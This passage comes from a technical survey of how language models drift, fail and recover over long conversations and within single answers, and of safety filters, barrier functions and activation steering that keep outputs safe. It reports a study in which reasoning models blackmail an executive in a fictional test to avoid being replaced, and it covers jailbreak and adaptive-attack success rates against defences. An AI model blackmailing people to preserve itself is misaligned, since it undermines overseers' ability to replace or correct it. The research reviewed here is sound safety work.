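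Divergence did stay bounded over the few turns measured, which is evidence against rapid compounding but not against slow growth over hundreds of turns. A slope near −1 would also mean that one turn's divergence hardly predicts the next, much as a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mainly on the latest message. Divergence could stay level even after a serious failure. For example, a model that misunderstood its task at turn 2 and never noticed could stay equally far from GPT-4.1 for the rest of the conversation.

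### Conversations that go wrong and stay wrong

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that failures of this kind are common when users reveal a task gradually. They split 600 instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then later mentions how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. The tasks were to write code, database queries, software commands, table captions and summaries, and to solve arithmetic problems. The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations.

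Models performed 39% worse on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when they received the original in one message. They kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single message, so the rewording was not the main cause. Performance dropped even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations, where a model could try an answer at every turn and receive credit for its best one.

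Laban and colleagues measure aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on repeated runs of one instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. In four of the six tasks, answers are either right (100) or wrong (0). If the success rate on one instruction falls from 95% to 60%, its 90th percentile stays at 100 while its 10th percentile drops from 100 to 0, so the whole loss counts as unreliability. The result still shows that the same instruction often succeeds in one run and fails in another.

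They conclude that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". The best test of this is an experiment on the four right-or-wrong tasks, in which a final message restated every piece:

| Average score | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a full restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |
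| Each turn repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

After the restatement, GPT-4o-mini recovered 16.1 of the 49.6 points it had lost, or 32% of its failed runs, and GPT-4o recovered 43% of its failed runs. Failed runs probably involve harder instructions, so fresh attempts at them would succeed less often than the overall single-message rates of 84% for GPT-4o-mini and 91% for GPT-4o. But even if every single-message failure came from those same runs, fresh attempts would still succeed on at least 69% of them for GPT-4o-mini and 78% for GPT-4o. The earlier conversation therefore did lasting harm, though many runs recovered. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), explains that the final message also told the model its earlier answers were wrong, which may have had a separate effect.

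Laban and colleagues attribute the failures partly to models that answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues tested the influence of past errors more directly. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the user named one word per turn. They then inserted wrong totals into the history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

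The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as other models in the conversation experiment. One difference is that the running-total task states everything clearly from the start, so a model has no missing details to guess.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do not lose ability in these conversations but misread what the user wants. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) to respond to gradually revealed tasks as they would to complete ones, which restored 92% to 100% of single-message performance. Feeding a model its own text therefore does not inevitably cause this drop in performance.

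### Newer models and longer runs

Laban's team repeated the conversation test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), the average accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In other tests, too, most of the loss came early. In *ToolTurns* (2026), every model lost more at the first follow-up request than at the second. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests, dropped at the first follow-up, and recovered slightly to 68.6% at the second. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 by the second follow-up and then roughly levelled off, while Claude Haiku kept declining. Neither test isolates the effect of the conversation, because the later questions differ from the opening ones. In *ToolTurns*,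 the judge also lacked some evidence from earlier turns.

Damage kept accumulating when a model's output became the only copy of its work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields. Each edit came with an instruction to reverse it, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again, so a perfect model would always restore the original. Every interaction was a new session, and only the edited document carried over.

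After 20 interactions, the three best models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. In a longer test, GPT 5.4's score was 73% after 20 interactions, 66% after 50 and 59% after 100, so the decline slowed but did not stop. Its losses also slowed early in the main test. It preserved 94.3% of the content over the first two interactions. At that rate, 56% would have been left after 20 interactions, but it preserved 71.5%.

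Although the averages change smoothly, about 80% of the total loss came from rare, sudden failures in which a pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points. The design also made recovery nearly impossible, because a model can't restore a number that an earlier session deleted.

### Predicting answers under repeated questioning

A simple Markov chain can represent both compounding and levelling off. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then sent "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row. At each turn, an answer is either right or wrong. Let u be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong, and v the chance that a wrong one becomes right. If a_i is the accuracy at turn i, then

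a_(i+1) = (1 − u) × a_i + v × (1 − a_i).

As in the earlier example of a process that moves between regions A and B, the long-run accuracy is v / (u + v), and each turn multiplies the gap between current and long-run accuracy by 1 − u − v. With u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the long-run accuracy is 33% whatever the initial accuracy, and an initial 41% falls to 34% after nine follow-ups. If wrong answers never become right, v is zero and accuracy falls as (1 − u)^i, which is the compounding formula again. Levelling off therefore requires some recovery. Even after the average has settled in this example, 6.7% of answers go from right to wrong at every turn, and as many go from wrong to right.

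He and colleagues estimated u and v from 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. With "Think again" on mathematics questions, the prediction for the tenth turn was 0.4 percentage points off for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points off for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The second error is large given that Gemini's accuracy fell by only about 10 points, from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%.

The long-run forecasts are less certain than these short-run ones. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the chain predicts that accuracy will eventually fall from 41.4% to 25.8%, but the lowest value in ten turns was 36.4%. The decline may be slow, or the chain may be wrong because it treats all questions alike. For example, a model might start with every answer right, never change half of them, and have a 20% chance per turn of losing each of the others, without ever regaining any. Its accuracy would fall towards 50%,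 but a fitted chain would have v = 0 and predict an eventual accuracy of zero.

A prediction near chance level may also mean that the model has begun to guess. If a question has five options and the model switches to one of the other four at random, v is a quarter of u and the long-run accuracy is 20%. The predicted value for GPT-4.1-nano under "You are wrong" is 21.8%. Random switching can also raise a very low score. He and colleagues suggest it may explain why GPT-4.1-nano, which began at about 10% on the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, gained roughly 2 points under all three follow-ups.

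In a control experiment that repeated 500 of the mathematics questions to Gemini nine times without any challenge, accuracy varied by no more than 2.8 points. The challenges therefore caused most of the decline, and the predicted long-run accuracy applies to a model that is challenged in this way.

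## Recovery from a wrong turn within one answer

A model can also make a mistake partway through a single answer, with no user to challenge it, and then either build on the mistake or correct it. Researchers test whether the mistake has settled the outcome by sampling many continuations of the partial answer and estimating its committor probability, which here is the chance that the answer ends up right.

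### Finding where an answer is decided

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this method to GPT-3.5. They went through one answer to each question token by token. At each position they tried up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The procedure used about a million tokens per answer, so they studied only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

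In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until token 34, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct one. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and after that almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. When token 34 was "Robin", the continuations ended very differently. Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a forking token. Using a statistical test, they found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, in 27% of answers to mathematical word problems, and in none of the answers about coin flips.

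A sudden collapse alone is not evidence of an attractor. The committor of a partial answer equals the average committor over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so it does not rise or fall on average. The same is true of the weight of the bad character in the Waluigi mixture. But every finished answer is either right or wrong, so each curve must end at 1 or 0. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, all its curves for that question start at 0.4 and must move to one of those values. A curve can still show where the movement happens and how abrupt it is.

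Bigelow and colleagues may have overstated how abrupt the changes are, because they weight each sampled continuation by its probability even though sampling already produces probable continuations more often. If two answers have chances of 60% and 40% and each has only one wording, this weighting raises the 60% to 69%. Counting the samples without weights would estimate the committor correctly.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which expected accuracy fell and then recovered within one solution. The study resampled 100 times from each sentence of a reasoning model's solutions to mathematics problems. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20, because it counted four binary digits for each base-16 digit. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct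 answer is 19. Expected accuracy declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began to convert the number to decimal. The model later identified the discrepancy between its two results and worked out the cause.

The model recovered even though its mistake was still in the context. The example does not show how common such recoveries are, because Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time and picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each.

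Other outcomes build up gradually. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. Forty solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it were selected, and the beginning of each was copied into a prompt that had no hint. The more of the reasoning was copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. A search for a single forking token would miss this kind of drift. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it was given the hint.

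### Removing and inserting thoughts

Resampling can also test whether an idea returns after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues studied four reasoning models in a fictional test where an AI system can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They took reasoning that had led to blackmail, replaced one sentence with a different one and let the model continue. If the idea reappeared, they resampled from there, and they counted the rounds needed to get rid of it. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the final decision. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

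A model could keep returning to an idea because it rereads the emails that suggest it, which are still in the prompt. This would resemble a system returning to its attractor even if the model's earlier reasoning had no influence.

They also inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, some handwritten and others produced by the model itself at the same point during resampling. The model's own sentences changed its decisions far more, in some cases eliminating blackmail completely, while the handwritten ones had almost no effect on decisions. Yet the handwritten sentences changed the plan in the surrounding text almost as often, in 65% of cases compared with 67% for the model's own. The models apparently left the original plan briefly and then returned to it. This is better evidence of a return after a disturbance than most of the conversation experiments provide, although the behaviour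 that returned was bad.

### Is a false statement a basin?

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (April 2026), Akarlar argues that hallucinations (plausible but false statements) are basins that a model enters easily but has difficulty leaving. Akarlar used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers, to generate 20 completions for each of 61 prompts, such as "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated.

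Akarlar then used activation patching, which tests whether an internal state affects the outcome. Akarlar saved the activations from a correct run and a hallucinated run of the same prompt, then copied the activation at one layer and one step from one run into the other, which continued from the altered state. Corruption means copying from the hallucinated run into the correct one, and correction means the reverse. Each figure below comes from 24 trials, except the averages.

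| Patch | Successful corruption | Successful correction |
|---|---|---|
| One step, average of all layers | 68.5% | 16.0% |
| One step, best layer | 87.5% (layer 20) | 33.3% (layer 24) |
| One step at layer 20, later test | 58.3% | 12.5% |
| Four steps at layer 20, later test | 75.0% | 33.3% |

Akarlar concludes from the last two rows that recovery requires sustained intervention, but the evidence is weak. The same one-step correction at layer 20 succeeded in 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of trials in three different tests, so the rise to 33.3% could be partly chance. A single step at layer 24 also reached 33.3%. The best layers may also have ranked first by chance. If all 28 layers had the average success rate, the best one would still do at least this well more than half the time, in either direction.

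The gap between corruption and correction is too large to be chance, but a basin may not be the cause. Without patching, only 10.4% of completions of the eight prompts used in these trials were correct. Akarlar does not report how often unpatched completions of these prompts were hallucinated, which is the matching baseline for corruption. Across all 27 prompts, the study's appendix implies that 55% of unpatched completions were hallucinated, compared with 32% that were correct. A smaller share of completions was correct for the eight prompts, so their hallucination rate was probably above 55%.

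A question usually has many wrong answers and few right ones, so a random disturbance is more likely to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. Suppose a patch only disrupts the run, and the model then answers as if it were starting again, with a 10% chance of being right and an 80% chance of being wrong. Corruption would succeed 80% of the time and correction 10%, even without a basin. Akarlar tested correction with unrelated activations and with activations from other hallucinated runs, which corrected no more than about 12.5% of runs. There was no equivalent test for corruption, such as copying an activation from one correct run into another.

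The early commitment also has a simple explanation. In the Myanmar example, the first token determines whether the answer is Naypyidaw, the capital, or Yangon, the largest city. By the next step, the model has already written part of the name, so recovering after a patch there would require it to retract its answer. Akarlar's classifier only searched the output for particular words.

### How many failed solutions could have succeeded?

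Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for where longer solutions go wrong. They had a small reasoning model attempt competition mathematics problems and used Gemini 3 Pro to mark the steps that introduced a fatal error. More than 85% of these errors began in the first 30% of a solution. This is partly because failed solutions tend to continue for a long time after the error. An error at step 20 is halfway through a 40-step solution but only a fifth of the way through a 100-step one.

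They then went back to the last valid step of each failed solution and generated several alternatives. In more than 20% of cases, at least one reached the correct answer. Failure was therefore not inevitable just before the error, but this doesn't show that the model could recover afterwards, because the new continuations no longer contained the mistake. The figure also depends on the number of attempts, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Comparing the success rates of resampling from just before and just after the error would measure how much harm the error did.

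Zhu and colleagues used these findings to build GUARD, a program that intervenes when the model's next token is unusually uncertain. It generates three short continuations, one ordinary and the others beginning with "Wait," or "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 59.8%, and output length grew from about 6,000 to 6,700 tokens. Much of the gain came from a different feature, which stops the model from reconsidering once it has used 80% of its token limit; without it, accuracy was 53.0%. Finishing in time therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as escaping errors.

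Awadhiya's *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics* (ICLR 2026) reverses Akarlar's picture by proposing that correct reasoning occupies deep, wide basins, while hallucinations are sharp and unstable. The method samples several solutions and gives more weight to those with low "energy", a quantity based on entropy. It raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.7% to 90.1%.

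Both results could arise because there are many wrong answers and few right ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single sample is usually wrong, but the right answer is the most common one across many samples. Combining samples then helps even if the model never moves from one answer to another. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a plain majority vote raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 19.6% to 21.1%. To support a claim about wide basins, an experimenter would have to disturb correct and incorrect solutions equally and show that the correct ones return more often than the imbalance between right and wrong answers predicts.

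### Training models to take text back

Some failures are easy to reverse with early intervention. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a program that scores a model's reasoning for safety and inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" when the score falls too low. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough to produce a safe answer. For one model, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 63% to 6%, while accuracy on visual mathematics questions stayed at about 65%. If unsafe reasoning were a deep basin from the start, such a small intervention should not have worked. But the phrase is an instruction that stays in the context, so the model may simply be following it.

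Developers can also train a model to interrupt itself. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns to produce a special reset token after a partial unsafe response and then start again. The user doesn't see the text before the token, but it stays in the model's context. The model was trained first on examples of unsafe beginnings followed by a reset and a safe answer, then on pairs of responses in which the better one reset only when necessary.

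Compared with similar training without resets, training with resets lowered the share of unsafe responses on 1,033 test prompts from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 10.6% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 2B. The Llama model reset on half of the prompts, which suggests many resets were unnecessary. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced useful text about 12% more slowly. These slowdowns apply to the safety prompts, since the models almost never reset on ordinary ones.

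Restarting a long answer to fix one bad sentence wastes work. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore trained models to return to any earlier point and replace only the faulty passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplified the procedure. Its model outputs a command to delete a given number of preceding tokens, and the program removes them from the displayed text.

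The training data matter as much as the command. Sel and colleagues found that a model trained on the 2025 method's data won only 28% of comparisons with an ordinary model, according to an AI judge. When they instead made training data by inserting violations into good answers, so that the original answer supplied the correct continuation, the win rate rose to 49%.

They then added reinforcement learning, in which another model judges each complete output:

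| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe, no deletion | +1 |
| Unsafe, no deletion | −1 |
| Deletion of a violation, good continuation | +1 |
| Deletion of a violation, poor continuation | −0.2 |
| Unnecessary deletion | −0.5 |

If the model can always continue well, these rewards favour deletion whenever the chance of a violation is above 3/7, or about 43%. They also give a corrected violation the same reward as an answer that was safe throughout, so they do little to discourage initial violations in a model that reliably corrects itself.

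On a test that tampers with the middle of an answer, attacks succeeded against the five original models 74% of the time on average. The rate fell to 4.6% after training on the edited answers and was the same after reinforcement learning, so the examples account for the whole gain on this test. Deletion can't undo an action that an agent has already taken.

### Training on flawed reasoning

A reasoning model can also learn to correct its course without deleting anything. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first measured how strongly early reasoning affects the outcome. A 32-billion-parameter model answered 72% of harmful requests safely, but only 35% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. When it continued from its own reasoning, the figure was 74%, as expected if this merely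 resumes an ordinary run.

Their training method, RECAP, starts some training rollouts with flawed reasoning from another model. This reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and leans towards refusal for harmless ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for a good final answer, which it can reach only by departing from the reasoning it was given. The table shows the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model, on scales where 100 is best.

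| Test | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Same requests, flawed reasoning at the start | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Safety against jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

The gains extended to requests without flawed openings, and total output was about as long as after ordinary reinforcement learning. Too much flawed reasoning in training made the results worse. When every harmful request had a flawed opening, the model did not learn to begin safely by itself, and it was less safe than when only a moderate share had one. Openings of 700 words also gave worse results than openings of 500. Training with safe openings was worse than training with no openings, because the model could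 earn the reward by following them.

*AdvChain* (2025) has a similar aim but uses imitation, fine-tuning models on written examples in which the reasoning goes wrong and is then corrected. The paper calls the problem a snowball effect, in which a small early deviation grows with each step.

RECAP makes safe behaviour return after a disturbance, as an attractor would, but the size of the disturbance hardly matters. Safety was 98.1% when flawed text replaced the model's entire reasoning, and 97.4% after three rounds of flawed reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to judge the request afresh, regardless of the earlier reasoning. The request is still in the context, so recovery does not require a pull that grows with distance from safe behaviour.

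Peng and colleagues measured recovery from reasoning that another model had written. A model may reject such text more easily than its own mistakes, since Macar and colleagues' models responded much less to inserted sentences than to ones they could have written themselves. The higher scores on ordinary requests don't show that the trained model corrects its own mistakes more often, because they could also come from making fewer mistakes. Resampling from the trained model's own first errors would distinguish between these explanations.

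## Safe sets and viability kernels for language models

The viability kernel is the set of states from which a model can still recover. Training a model to delete bad text or reject flawed reasoning can help it recover, but does not identify these states. While a system runs, a safety filter allows any action that keeps the next state inside the kernel and replaces any other action with a safe one. Researchers have built such filters for language models by tracking either the effects of an agent's actions on the world or the model's internal activations.

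### The best achievable margin

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) take the first approach in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They object that most guardrails for AI agents only detect and block, which does not help an agent steering a car towards an obstacle. So they define failure by outcomes in the world, not by the wording of a reply.

The world state s might include the contents of a shopping cart. The failure margin ℓ(s) is the distance to failure, positive while the state is acceptable and negative once it is not. For an agent with a spending limit, it is the budget minus the cart total. The agent can't observe s directly, so it works from z, an encoding of its recent observations and actions. The value of z is

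V(z) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ].

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The minimum corresponds to the moment when a policy comes closest to failure, and the maximum corresponds to the policy that stays furthest from failure at its closest moment. The maximal safe set, which consists of all states with V(z) ≥ 0, is the viability kernel described in terms of what the agent knows.

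Suppose a cart holds items at $40, $30, $20, $10 and $5, and the budget is $50. The agent can remove two items before checkout, and only the total at checkout counts.

| First item removed | Lowest possible total at checkout | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $35 | 15 |
| $30 | $35 | 15 |
| $20 | $45 | 5 |
| $10 | $55 | −5 |
| $5 | $60 | −10 |

Removing the $5 item brings the total closer to the budget but makes failure certain. A filter would block removing either the $5 item or the $10 item. It would allow removing the $20 item because the agent can still succeed afterwards, even though this is not the best choice.

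The value also satisfies a Bellman equation, which links each state to the next:

V(z) = max over actions a of min{ ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)] }.

Here s′ and z′ are the values of s and z after action a, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The value of an action is therefore the smaller of the margin just after it and the average value of what follows. Pandya and colleagues' filter estimates this value for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate.

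These estimates come from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning in simulators. Each token counts as an action, but the margin changes only when the agent has finished writing and its command takes effect. The filter needs no access to the agent's weights, so one filter can guard several agents.

### Driving, shopping and advising a driver

In the driving simulation, a model reads a text description of nearby obstacles and chooses one of three steering commands. Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive by itself:

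| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained on that filter's choice of action | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Their learned filter | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The learned filter came within eight points of the best possible version. The two GPT models had no training on the task, so they are weak baselines. The filter was worse at recognising danger than at driving. It flagged only 56% of the actions that led to failure even when it took over afterwards, because it overestimated its ability to recover.

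Pandya and colleagues then let other models drive and had each guardrail intervene only when its monitor raised an alarm. One rival monitor was LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, retrained to predict whether the next action would immediately cause a failure. They paired it with the model in the second row of the table, which drives well by itself, but success rates hardly improved. The monitor reacted only when a crash was one step away, and by then steering often couldn't prevent it. The learned filter intervened earlier and had the highest success rate with every driver. This supports the kernel idea directly, because the rival had a good fallback and lacked only a warning that failure was becoming unavoidable.

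The shopping test had only eight starting carts and let the agent remove up to five items. The learned filter and GPT-4o each kept seven carts within a $50 budget, and the filter's base model kept five. A difference of two carts is too small to support a conclusion.

In the third test, the filter gave spoken-style advice to a driver played by another Llama model. The prompt already contained the correct action, so the test measured how persuasively the filter could phrase it. With advice at every step, an ordinary driver reached the goal in 84.9% of runs, compared with 82.4% when the filter's base model gave the advice. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the figures were 53.3% and 42.9%. When the filter spoke only after its own monitor raised an alarm, the ordinary driver succeeded in 64.2% of runs, which is better than the 44.9% without advice but far below the 84.9% with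 advice at every step. Failures rose from 15.1% with advice at every step to 25.4%. The monitor probably missed some dangerous moments or reacted late.

### Predicting harmful text from activations

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied similar mathematics inside the model. Reachability analysis starts from a set of failures and finds all the states that lead to it. Their state is the activation at layer 20 for the latest token, and they assume greedy decoding, so each text has only one possible continuation. Failure means that a classifier trained on tweets gives the text a probability of at least 50% of being offensive. The margin is 0.5 minus that probability, and a small network learns to predict the lowest margin in the rest of the response:

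V(z_t) = min over τ from t to T of ℓ(z_τ).

This formula has no maximum over policies, so it describes what the model will do if nobody intervenes. The states with V ≤ 0 are therefore an estimate of the basin of offensive text, not of the states outside the viability kernel, where no correction would help.

The experiments show how much the two sets differ. When V drops below a threshold, the program tries small random changes to the activation and keeps the one with the highest V. Karnik and Bansal tested this on prompts that had led five open models to unsafe responses. The main version made 54% to 85% of the responses safe, with Falcon-7B the lowest and Qwen2-1.5B the highest. A small correction prevented a harmful completion in most of these cases, although Karnik and Bansal describe one as inevitable once V is negative.

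The monitor gave early warnings, on average 7 to 12 tokens into an unsafe response, but it also raised many false alarms. For Llama 2 7B, it flagged 98.5% of unsafe responses and 25% of safe ones. About 14% of this model's responses to the test prompts were unsafe. In 1,000 responses, the monitor would therefore flag 139 of the 141 unsafe ones and about 215 of the 859 safe ones, so most alarms would be false.

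The safety figures also depend on the tweet classifier, which supplied both the training signal and the final score. It could rate dangerous advice as safe if the wording is polite, and it doesn't penalise nonsense, such as a corrected response that included a question about how readers would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm. In all five models, the corrected responses were less closely related to their prompts than responses from two competing methods.

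### What a corrector could save

A small example separates the states that a system keeps safe by itself from those that a corrector could save. Suppose a number x grows by 20% at every step, and the system fails when x reaches 10 or −10. A corrector can add a number u between −1 and 1 at each step:

next x = 1.2x + u.

Without corrections, every starting point except 0 leads to failure. The corrector can cancel the growth when 0.2 × |x| is at most 1, so the viability kernel runs from −5 to 5. From x = 6, even the best corrections still let x grow to 6.2, then 6.44, and past 10 at the ninth step.

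The edge of the kernel, at x = 5, is the last point at which intervention still works, so a filter that waited until x was close to 10 would act too late. One that acted whenever the uncorrected system was heading for failure would intervene from almost every starting point. The position of the edge depends on the corrector's strength. If u can be as large as 2, the corrector can cancel the growth everywhere short of failure, so the system can be saved at any point before it fails.

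### The barrier condition

A control barrier function keeps a system safe without predicting its whole future. It is a function b that is positive inside a safe region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

rate of change of b ≥ −α × b.

The positive number α sets how fast the system may approach the boundary. In discrete time, the condition requires the next value of b to be at least (1 − α) times its current value. With α = 0.5, b may fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.2, but it never becomes negative. If the system starts outside the safe set at b = −0.8, b must rise to at least −0.4 and then to at least −0.2, so the violation shrinks.

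The guarantee requires every state in the region to have an available action that satisfies the condition. The system can then stay in the region forever, so the region lies within the viability kernel. A classifier that only separates failed states from the rest may accept a region without this property. For example, it would accept state 4 of the toy spaceship, which is still in the air but certain to crash.

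*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains small neural networks to distinguish activations in safe responses from those in unsafe ones, and uses the networks as barriers. It labels every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, even in a harmless opening, so the networks partly learn to predict what the model will write. At each token, the method makes the smallest change to the activation that satisfies the barrier condition. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used against persona drift, is a simpler, related method with a fixed direction and threshold.

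Tran and colleagues assume that a correction can move the activation by any amount in any direction. Under that assumption, the program can satisfy the condition almost everywhere, so almost every state is recoverable. They prove that each correction satisfies the condition in an approximation that holds near the current activation. They acknowledge that the result depends on the accuracy of the learned barriers and gives no worst-case guarantee for the text.

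The proved rate of recovery is also slow. With their default α of 0.01, a violation need shrink by only 1% per token, so halving it can take 69 tokens. The experimental results are much better than the theorem requires:

| Model | Success of nine standard attacks | Success of adaptive attack | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
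| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The adaptive attack is a harder test than the nine standard attacks because it was new and optimised its prompts against the defended model. Tran and colleagues had used the standard attacks, with different harmful requests, to produce training data. The adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time against Gemma, with large differences between runs. Tran and colleagues report that their method preserves the models' usefulness, but Qwen2's mathematics score fell by almost half.

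Stronger corrections made the model less useful. With α = 1, the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen2 only 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests instead of 28%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. Combining barriers worked better than using one. Fourteen barriers were each trained on a different category of harm. Using one at a time reduced Qwen2's rate of harmful responses from 22.8% to an average of 4.7%, and using all fourteen together reduced it to 0.9%.

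### Proofs about an idealised model

Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, ask how little control is enough. They add one token before the prompt and let a controller change that token's vector as it passes through the layers. Their equations treat depth in the network as time, so the theory covers the production of a single token. Because the controlled token affects the last token only through attention, it can change how fast the last token's vector moves but can't shift that vector directly. They therefore need a second-order version of the barrier condition.

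The paper proves that, for almost every choice of attention weights, this control is enough to keep a toxicity score below a threshold, provided the score is a smooth function with no flat points near or beyond the edge of the safe region. It contains no experiments and does not design a controller.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that "almost every" applies to each state separately. A particular model could still have states where the control fails, so someone has to check its weights. They also add a safety margin, which can absorb a limited classifier error. Suppose the toxicity threshold is 0.5, the margin is 0.1, and the smooth classifier used by the controller is never wrong by more than 0.04. The controller then keeps the smooth classifier's score at or below 0.4, so the true score stays at or below 0.44.

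Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the mathematical model and the score, not to deployed language models. The theory allows corrections of any size and leaves out random sampling, so the program might pick a different token from the one assumed in the score. A filter can also act during sampling. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes one that removes undesirable words from the model's options. Such a filter can set a token's probability to exactly zero if it detects that the token is harmful.

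### When the kernel adds nothing

If failure means harmful text and the program may stop at any point, stopping keeps the margin at its present value, ℓ(z). No policy can do better, because the minimum that defines V(z) includes the present margin. Therefore V(z) = ℓ(z), and the viability kernel is the same set of states that the classifier defining failure already marks as safe.

Karnik and Bansal's monitor is in this position when its only response is to halt. Safety in their sense then requires only that the program check each new token before showing it, though early warning may still be useful, for instance to leave time for a better reply. Halting also explains why the LlamaGuard monitor by itself had the lowest failure rate in the driving tests. When it refused an action, the simulation ended before the crash. Pandya and colleagues call this cheating, because a real car would keep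 moving after a refusal.

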